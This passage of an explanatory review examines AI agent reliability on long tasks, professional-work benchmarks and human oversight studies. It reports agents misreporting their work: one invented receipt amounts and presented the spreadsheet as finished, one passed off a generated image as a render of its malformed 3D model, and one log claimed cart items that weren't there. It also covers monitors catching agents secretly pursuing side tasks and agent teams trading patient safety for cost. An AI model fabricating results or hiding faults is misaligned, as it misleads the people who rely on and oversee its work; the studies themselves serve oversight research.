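The headline result is easy to misread because of how consistency is measured. If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its outcome score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that fails all five attempts scores 1, the same as one that succeeds all five times, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. A model that goes from always failing to usually succeeding is therefore rated less consistent. The overall score also gives credit for taking similar actions and using similar amounts of computing on each run, which many users wouldn't care about. The score can therefore stay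 nearly flat even if agents succeed every time on many more tasks than before.

Their results on confidence, which they measured by asking each agent afterwards how confident it was, matter more for supervision. Newer models are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But an agent can be perfectly calibrated without helping its supervisor decide which jobs to check, for example by reporting 80 percent confidence in every job and succeeding at 80 percent of them. The agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures had generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it hadn't noticeably improved, and in some of the newest models it had become worse. Until agents can make this distinction dependably, a supervisor who checks only the jobs with low reported confidence will miss some failures.

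### Experiments that make tasks longer

Researchers can measure how risk changes within a task by adding more steps of the same type. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached. At each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had the plan and all the information it needed, so only its execution could fail. The test covered Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which answered without writing out their reasoning. Nearly all of them did the first step almost perfectly. Even the best, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

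Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. To see why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. With a completely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that training teaches a model to continue whatever pattern is in its context, including a pattern of mistakes. Larger models handled length better but were just as vulnerable to their own errors.

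Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason step by step before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. A separate test measured the longest sum a model could do in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's agents mostly reason before they act, so the simple form of self-conditioning probably matters less than it did.

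Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, used a task closer to agent work. The agent had to follow a hidden chain of records, opening each one to learn where to go next. Here are the success rates for five of the nine models:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
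| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

If the risk of failure were the same at every step, DeepSeek-V3's 67 percent success rate at eight steps would imply 82 percent at four steps and 45 percent at 16. It actually did better than that at four steps and worse at 16, and the other four models show a similar sharp drop. This is some evidence that the risk per step rises during a task, and it comes from the sort of experiment Zhao says is necessary. However, it is weak evidence about current agents. The models are far behind those of late 2026, and each published rate probably rests on only 15 attempts, since every rate is close to a multiple of one-fifteenth.

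In Mittal's longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last third. Some of that drop may come from earlier errors carrying over, since an account balance that is wrong at step five will usually still be wrong at step six. Sinha and colleagues avoided this by scoring each addition separately from the total the model started with.

Counting identical steps also leaves out much of what makes real projects hard. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, a post that draws on experience at METR, attributes these failures partly to accumulating errors. It adds that long tasks tend to need more judgment, more specialized knowledge and better time management. An agent could get better at every routine step and still fail because it spent six of its eight hours on a hopeless approach.

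Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened more realistic tasks by inserting steps the agent couldn't skip or by joining several tasks together. They recorded more than 3,100 runs of agents working with websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, mostly comparing GPT-5 mini with Claude Sonnet 4. In all four settings, success dropped sharply beyond a certain task length, which was shorter for websites than for operating systems and databases.

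An agent that succeeds on 70 percent of single tasks will complete three in a row only 34 percent of the time, even if its mistakes are independent. A steep drop in success therefore doesn't by itself show that one error leads to another. Individual failures show more about how errors accumulate. In one database case, an early table mistakenly included deleted records, so every later analysis that used the table included them too. In another case, a shopping agent correctly filtered for new goods, then put a refurbished item in the basket many pages later.

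Khanal and colleagues compared kinds of work directly by running ten open models, which anyone can download, on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. Each model tried each task three times with each of two versions of the surrounding software, for 23,392 runs in total. With the standard version, the average success rate fell from 76 percent on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52 percent on those that take two hours or more.

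The decline depended heavily on the kind of work. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, the score for software tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while the score for document processing barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need four to eight actions from an agent, whereas software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. Human time is therefore a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to fail, and a hazard rate per human minute can't be the same across occupations.

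Khanal and colleagues also conclude that success falls faster than independent errors would predict, but their examples come from weaker models. They predict the success rate on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours by raising the short-task rate to the fourth power. DeepSeek V3 solved 93 percent of the short tasks, so it should have solved about 74 percent of the longer ones, but it solved 85 percent. Two of the other three strongest models also did better than predicted. These models have since fallen behind the frontier too, but the comparison suggests that the faster decline is more a weakness of poor agents than a general law.

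### Remedies that change the arithmetic

Programming agents can run automatic tests after every few changes, which keeps a mistake from spoiling everything that follows. In the 100-step task with 99 percent accuracy per step, an agent could test each block of ten steps. If the tests catch nine in ten faulty blocks and the agent redoes each block that fails its test, the finished task is correct about 90 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent without tests. The agent needs only about a tenth more steps.

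How well checkpoints catch errors depends on their tests. An agent can pass a weak test at every checkpoint and still deliver a faulty program. Chen and colleagues cite studies of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents try to repair real software. In those studies, a substantial share of the apparent successes came from weak tests or leaked training data rather than genuine repairs.

Checkpoints also require a decision about what to pass on from one finished piece of work to the next. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced self-conditioning in models that don't reason before answering. But Mittal found that success fell faster as tasks got longer when agents kept only a shortened history. Khanal and colleagues found that letting agents keep their own notes didn't improve performance on long tasks for any of the ten models, and usually worsened it. These results are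 compatible if losing needed facts does more harm than keeping old mistakes. A good checkpoint would pass on only a correct and complete statement of where the work stands.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to an extreme case, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. An agent that made one error in every 1,000 moves would have practically no chance of finishing.

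The system made a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call included only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The system requested each move several times and accepted an answer once it had appeared three more times than any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong. It completed all the moves without an error.

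If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case, the right answer wins by a margin of k votes with probability:

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If the model errs on one move in 1,000, a margin of two votes gives the system a 35 percent chance of completing the million moves, and a margin of three gives it a 99.9 percent chance. Even a model that erred on one move in ten would have a 98 percent chance with a margin of eight. The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so making a task a thousand times longer adds just a few votes per step.

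Voting works this well only when someone has divided the work into small steps with answers that are easy to compare. The right answer must also be more common than any wrong one, and different calls mustn't keep making the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps themselves. They also calculate that costs rise exponentially with the number of steps behind each vote, because two long sequences of decisions rarely match exactly. This may be why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only marginally when a model had to do a long sum in one turn.

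Much routine record processing comes close to meeting these conditions. Copying the date and amount from each of 100,000 invoices is a series of small steps with clear answers, and the totals provide a further check. Programming partly meets the conditions, because tests can check code even when no two attempts look alike. Planning how to enter a new market doesn't meet them, because it has no agreed list of steps and several answers may be good.

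Voting among copies of the agent would work for matching ordinary payments on the accountant's bank statement to ledger entries. It wouldn't have stopped the false $4,800 entry, though, because every copy would have been missing the same invoice.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the Towers of Hanoi. Such programs can also do some of the work that suits voting best. If a company can specify every step in advance, it may need only a workflow, not an agent.

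## Tests on paid professional work

An agent can get most of the steps in a job right and still deliver something nobody would pay for. Several tests therefore give agents work that people are paid to do and have experts judge the result. Scores vary widely. In November 2026, the best agent did acceptable work on 41 percent of the freelance projects in one test, while in another no model met the standard expected of an employee.

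### Freelance projects and the reasonable client

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index (RLI), described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers hired 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After adding some work from other sources and discarding unsuitable projects, they had 240 projects. Each includes a client's brief, the files needed for the job and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 29 hours and $633.

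One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover. The agent gets the brief and the files, and three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent's work passes if most of them think that it satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

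This standard is stricter than the market's in one way. The freelancer's version always counts as a success because the researchers kept only finished work of professional quality, and nobody knows how often a second freelancer would have matched it. The evaluators agreed with one another 94 percent of the time, but that meant little when nearly every project failed, because evaluators who simply rejected every project would also have agreed.

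### From six projects to 99

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, or six of the 240. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* breaks down the failures, some of which had more than one cause. About 46 percent were of poor quality, 36 percent were incomplete, 18 percent had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files, and 15 percent had inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

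By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent. In the November 10 ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, or about 99 projects, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The next best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21 percent.

The Center for AI Safety describes this as a doubling every three months, which fits the start and end points. But the agents were also given more resources, so better models don't account for the whole gain. In 2025 each agent had at most $30 to spend on a project. The Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July, Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized its drafts. The rise was also uneven. Fable 5.1 scored only 17.9 percent, so about 60 percent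 of the total increase came with a single new model.

A client could try the agent first and hire a freelancer if the result was bad. At Fable 5.2's success rate, this saves money on a $633 project if running the agent and checking its work cost less than about $261 together. On a $200 project the limit is $83, so an agent that used all of Fable 5's July budget of $150 would be too expensive even without the check.

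For a client deciding which projects to give agents, the kind of work is a better guide than how long it takes a person. Agents do best at sound effects, logos, reports and finding data, and worst at projects with many files that must be consistent with each other, such as architectural drawings. In July, their success rate did not fall as the human working time rose. They failed at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. In software, by contrast, longer tasks are usually harder.

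### An AI judge that accepts too much

Paying experts to evaluate every project is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would. The Center adjusted the judge until it passed about the same share of earlier models' projects as human evaluators had, roughly 3 percent, and then tried it on two newer models.

People accepted 6.3 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the AI judge accepted 17.9 percent. Even if the judge accepted every project that people did, people had rejected about two-thirds of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted, and more than half for Opus 4.8. Catalini and colleagues warned that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the agent it checks, and these results provide some of the measurements their argument lacked.

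In one project, the client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 produced a crude, malformed model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on it. To notice the mismatch, a checker has to open the model in the right program and inspect its geometry, and current agents are weak at operating such programs.

AI checking was still useful in a smaller role. The judge ranked the models almost correctly, and the critic agent improved the work by sending it back for revision. A company could sensibly use an AI critic to improve drafts and have a person decide whether to accept them.

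### Office documents, judged blind

OpenAI's GDPval test gives a much more favorable impression of agents. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts from the same occupation then compared a model's version with a professional's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie.

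The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied about 47 percent of the time. OpenAI later reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 (March 2026). Newer models are often scored instead on GDPval-AA, a variant that rates models against one another. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rating of 1,861 for that model, which helps in choosing between models but doesn't show how often it beats an expert.

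Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what an employer would save once an expert had to review the work. These are their results for GPT-5, which won or tied about 39 percent of the time:

| Way of working | Average time per task | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 6.7 hours | $361 |
| GPT-5 alone, with no review | 4.5 minutes | Under $1 |
| GPT-5 tries once; the expert reviews the work and redoes failures | 6.0 hours | About $306 |
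| GPT-5 tries again until the expert accepts the work | 4.8 hours | About $221 |

Without review, GPT-5 is about 90 times as fast as the expert. When the expert reviews a single attempt by the model and does the task herself if the attempt is inadequate, the employer saves only about a tenth of the time and 15 percent of the money, because the review takes 109 minutes on average and she still has to do most of the tasks.

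With a better model, such as GPT-5.4 at 83 percent, a single attempt plus a review would take about three hours per task, less than half the expert's time. But if the review still takes 109 minutes, even a perfect model would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast. Any greater gain would require reviewing faster or skipping the review.

The estimate assumes that the expert notices every failure, which makes the agent look better than it is. It also assumes that she starts over when a draft fails, which makes the agent look worse, because she could often repair the draft. The last row of the table is probably too optimistic, since a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

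### Watching people and agents do the same job

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compared how people and agents work, because finished work doesn't show where an agent went wrong. The researchers recorded people and agents doing the same tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and used software to turn their clicks, keystrokes and commands into a list of steps.

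The agents followed broadly the same steps as people but carried them out by writing programs, even in design, where people draw and adjust things on a screen. This makes it harder for a supervisor to step in halfway, because a designer can see at once what is wrong with a colleague's half-finished logo but not with the program that will draw one.

The agents took about 88 percent less time than the people and cost 90 to 96 percent less, but their work was worse and they often hid its faults. One agent couldn't read the receipts it was supposed to enter in a spreadsheet, so it made up plausible amounts and handed over the sheet as finished. A person who can't read a receipt usually asks someone. An employer who compared only speed and price would miss such errors.

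Dividing the steps between a person and the agent worked better in one demonstration. The person found the files, which the agent had struggled to do, and the agent did the analysis. Together they got the correct result in about 69 percent less time than a person took alone. This is only one example, and it depended on knowing which step the agent would fail.

Some of the people also chose to use AI tools. Those who used them for particular steps worked about 24 percent faster, while those who handed over the whole process worked about 18 percent slower, largely because they had to check and correct the output. The researchers didn't assign people to these methods, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The agents date from 2025, so a similar comparison today would probably show fewer failures.

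### Why the scores are so far apart

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law. They expect models that improve on these benchmarks to become more useful in practice, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that agents can take over a profession. Epoch AI, the research group where both work, has since tested models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects.

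| Test | What the agent gets | What the score counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Detailed instructions and the files | An expert prefers the agent's work or calls it a tie | 83% (GPT-5.4) |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and the files | A client would accept the work | 41% (Fable 5.2) |
| Epoch's own work | A task for which it must find the context | Share of the requirements met | 65% (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |
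| Epoch's own work, later models | The same | The work meets the standard for an employee | No model did |

The 65 percent comes from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), and the last row comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Both results can be true. If a report has ten requirements and an agent has a 65 percent chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it meets all ten only about 1 percent of the time. An editor might find a draft that meets most of the requirements very useful, but she couldn't publish it.

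The same arithmetic may explain the sudden jump on RLI, since steady improvement on small tasks can abruptly increase how many whole projects an employer can hand over. If a project has ten parts that all have to be good, raising the chance that each one is good from 84 to 92 percent raises the share of acceptable projects from about 17 to 43 percent. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI work from experienced workers, on over 6,000 text-based tasks, and found broad, steady improvement with few abrupt leaps.

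A win on GDPval means only that an expert liked the AI's document at least as much as a professional's, which doesn't show that either was ready to send. RLI also compares agents' work with a professional's, but it measures whether a client would accept the work too.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes part of the gap between GDPval and RLI to GDPval's instructions being more detailed than those freelance clients give. That is plausible, but RLI's briefs and files also had to contain enough information to finish the job. Neither test requires an agent to discover that information it needs is elsewhere, as the accountant's agent did when the decisive invoice was in someone else's inbox. Epoch's tasks come closer to requiring this, which may be one reason even the strongest models fell short.

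Scores also depend on the kind of work, so a company that processes orders would learn little from a test of design projects. On RLI, which includes many design and video projects, Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable led by only 51 to 41 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat both with 54 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

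### What a finished project leaves out

RLI judges a single delivery, while real clients ask for changes. In July, evaluators thought Fable 5's engagement ring looked good until they saw that the prongs holding the stone were crude. A jeweler could have pointed that out in one message. An employer considering the agent as a supervised tool would need to know how many of the rejected projects a few such comments would have fixed, but the score doesn't show this.

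RLI also excludes work that involves talking to clients, such as tutoring and customer service, and work that takes months to show results, such as improving a website's search ranking. None of these tests makes an agent responsible for a set of accounts for a full year or requires it to settle a disagreement between two managers. A bookkeeper who does both might not produce any document that an evaluator could compare with another.

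Pass rates also treat all failures alike. A video that stops after 20 seconds does the client little harm, because she notices immediately and hires someone else. A spreadsheet of invented expenses may go unnoticed in the accounts and end up in a tax return. Both count as one failed project, so an agent could improve its score by finishing more videos without becoming any safer to use for unsupervised bookkeeping.

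## Experiments on people who work with AI and check its output

A spreadsheet of invented expenses does little damage if the recipient notices that they are invented. The cost models above use assumed values for the cost of the recipient's check and the share of failures it catches. Experiments give some idea of the real values. In several of them, people misjudged how long they had worked or how well they had checked.

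### Prompting, waiting, reviewing and repairing

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, run by METR. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large, mature software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to shorten the work by 24 percent, and afterwards still believed it had shortened it by 20 percent.

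Screen recordings show that, with AI, the programmers wrote less code and looked up less information themselves, but they spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4 percent waiting for it. They also spent time prompting, and somewhat more time than without AI doing nothing visible on screen. On a task that takes two hours without AI, the slowdown adds 23 minutes, and reviewing, cleaning up and waiting take about 19. Even if the AI had answered instantly and its output had needed no checking or cleanup, the programmers would have taken about as long as they did without it. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most of them reported making major changes to its code.

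This was a hard setting for AI because the programmers knew their projects very well and the projects had demanding standards. AI slowed the programmers more on the tasks they knew best. The models they used are far behind today's.

METR (2026) started a new trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. AI shortened tasks by 18 percent for the original group (95% interval from 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer) and by 4 percent for the newcomers (15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer). METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

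Holding tasks back can bias the result substantially. Suppose AI halves the time for four in ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, saving 20 percent overall. If programmers hold back half of the tasks that benefit, the measured saving falls to 12.5 percent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the 2025 trial describes having done the same, so the original result may overstate the slowdown too.

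Agents also made the timing unreliable. A programmer who gives one task to an agent and works on another while it runs can't easily say how long the first one took. She doesn't spend that time waiting, but she has to remember where she left off when she returns to the first task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial method unreliable for both reasons.

Engineers' own accounts give a rough idea of what supervision involves now. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026), a case study of engineers who use coding agents, collected 67 answers about where they had lost time. Of these, 49 percent mentioned wrong or poor output, 21 percent prompting and steering, and 18 percent checking. These percentages don't measure how much time each problem took. Agents made work more mentally demanding for 31 percent of technical users and less demanding for 51 percent.

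Studies of programmers also disagree partly because they measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 measures related to productivity in the research on coding assistants, while a typical study uses only five. They conclude that assistants can help, but the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for all settings.

### When a person and an AI do better together

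Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The studies were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and mostly tested older, non-generative AI systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and found the same pattern.

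| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments | 420 papers |
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The numbers are differences in average performance, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

In the 2024 review, the outcome depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The pair beat both by 0.46 when the person was better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. In one experiment the review describes, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone scored 81 percent and the two together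 90 percent.

A plausible explanation is that people who know more than the AI also know when to overrule it. On a yes-or-no question, overruling the AI either corrects an error or creates one, so it helps only if the AI was wrong in more than half of the cases where it is overruled. The hotel-review AI was wrong 27 percent of the time, so someone who overruled it at random would have made almost three right answers wrong for each error she corrected.

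In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. This is more like an accountant ruling on every entry than one reviewing a finished ledger. Compared with the better of the two working alone, human-AI pairs did better at creating things than at deciding between options, but their average advantage on creative tasks was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

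The 2026 review found better results when the person and the AI did different parts of a task. This is a correlation, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Only 171 of the review's 1,955 comparisons include a result for AI alone. AI agents did nearly all of the searching and data extraction for the review, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

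These reviews are evidence against having a person decide every case once the agent is better than she is. They don't show that she should stop checking, because trivial and ruinous errors count equally in an average. A reviewer who makes ten correct low-stakes answers wrong but prevents one $20,000 loss lowers the average accuracy and is still worth her wages.

The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. Human–AI pairs tended to do better in studies where participants were told how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with good joint results when participants also got this feedback, and with poor ones when they didn't. In many offices, feedback takes months, so the accountant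 might not learn about the false $4,800 entry until the annual audit.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025, updated October 2026), Ju and Aral studied agents more directly. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on ads for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, edit text, and choose or generate images, but only a person could submit an ad. Teams with an agent made 50 percent more ads per worker and wrote better text, while all-human teams produced better images. When the researchers ran the ads on the social network X, those from both kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

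One person with an agent made about three-quarters as many ads as two people together, which is a good result for an employer who would otherwise pay two salaries. Compared with people who had a human partner, those with an agent made 73 percent fewer edits to the text themselves, delegated more, and produced ads that were more alike. But because the experiment compared an agent with a human partner, it can't show how much the people improved on what the agent would have produced alone.

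### What people miss when they check

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent returned correct code, code that visibly failed, or code that passed the automatic checks but had a silent defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and often remained highly confident when they did. Some ran only generic checks that produced no evidence of the defect, while others saw such evidence and misread it.

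The researchers had first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several said they checked less after a run of good results. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Many had good reasons for checking less, since they were saving their attention for higher-stakes work. But some didn't notice they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Users can edit its plan, approve important actions and take over the browser at any time. Even so, 16 of 31 finished attempts at three everyday tasks ended with a wrong result. The task with the most errors was calculating how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, where 10 of 12 attempts went wrong. In one attempt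 at ordering food, the participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

These figures include only the errors that remained after supervision, so they don't show what share of errors people caught. The study had only 12 participants, and the agent was weaker than today's agents. Still, the participants had every control that designers usually recommend, and the errors were small enough to overlook.

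The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people tried it and found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster than with the old interface. Their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

This is a mixed result for the white-box agents that Unger and Narayanan want. In the cost model, faster checking makes supervision worthwhile for more jobs even if people catch no more failures. But added confidence could lead people to stop checking too soon. The study, with only twelve people, was also too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy.

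### Volume, fatigue and lost practice

In workplaces, reviewers have a queue of work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 programmers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The researchers measured output by counting pull requests, the sets of code changes that programmers submit for approval. They compared each programmer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose use hadn't changed. Programmers weren't randomly assigned to use AI. Output rose by about 12 percent at first and took roughly nine months of use to double.

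The number of changes per reviewer doubled, and the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Over the same period, the share that AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

The company did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards. Perhaps the missing comments had rarely prevented anything serious, or the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for. The researchers take the lack of an increase as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reversals are a crude measure that misses slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

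An agent that keeps asking for permission can create a similar queue for a single user. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a safeguard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. By the 300th harmless request, the reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", so the more cautious safeguard may let more harm through. The example is hypothetical, but some users do turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had done this, and in 31 the user had approved a command without being able to see what it would do. Because these are all reports of damage, they can't be used to measure how often approval requests prevent it.

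How many agents one person can oversee depends partly on how often each one needs attention. If each agent works for 30 minutes and then needs a six-minute review, one person can just keep up with six. If she also needs three minutes to remember what each agent was doing, she can manage only four. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), nearly 29 percent of a group of users inside OpenAI had at some point run at least five coding agents at once. Participants who tried *ParallelPilot* (2026), an interface for supervising several coding agents, found it helped them coordinate and monitor the work. Neither finding shows that people can check the work of five agents well, because running an agent takes much less attention than finding its mistakes.

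*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that oversight gets worse with time because supervising an agent wears down the abilities that supervision requires. People who hand over a task practice it less, lose track of what the system is doing and come to trust it too much, which leaves them less able to step in when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The paper also argues that because AI companies partly train models on human feedback, careless approvals could teach agents to produce work that is easy to approve without reading.

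Their paper argues from a literature review and contains no new data. The review covers long-standing research on automation, programmers' complaints that supervising agents is tedious, and a brain-activity study in which people wrote essays with a language model. That study found reduced brain connectivity, which is a poor guide to whether an accountant will spot a false entry. A direct test would give reviewers similar planted errors before and after six months of working with agents, and compare them with people who kept doing the work by hand. Supervisors plausibly lose skill, but how fast is unknown without such a test.

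Mitchell and her co-authors reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize while a long plan is still under way. This difference matters for an agent that asks for approval at every step, but less for one that works alone and hands over a draft, as in the accountant's second version.

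### Letting AI do the checking

An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, but it has to be able to judge the work. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE* with pairs of AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs for which the researchers were confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

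The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the higher-scoring proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another researcher and 50 percent for guessing. The margin of error for each model is about ten points either way, so even the best one may have done little better than guessing.

Researchers found this hard too, agreeing with each other only 53 percent of the time before the discussion and filtering. The benchmark therefore shows that AI reviewers are weak where experts barely agree, so it is a poor guide to how well AI would check whether an invoice matches a payment. The AI judge of freelance projects is a worrying precedent from more ordinary work, because people had rejected most of the newer models' projects that it accepted.

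In a different test, METR had models monitor an agent and report when it was secretly working on a second task. Their success depended on the monitor's strength relative to the agent's, so a company that upgrades its agent may also have to upgrade its monitor.

An AI reviewer also has to act on the problems it finds. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. Each agent or team had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

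The teams tended to sacrifice safety. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs the same model wrote alone. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A model's strength, or its behavior when working alone, is therefore a poor predictor of how a team of its copies will behave.

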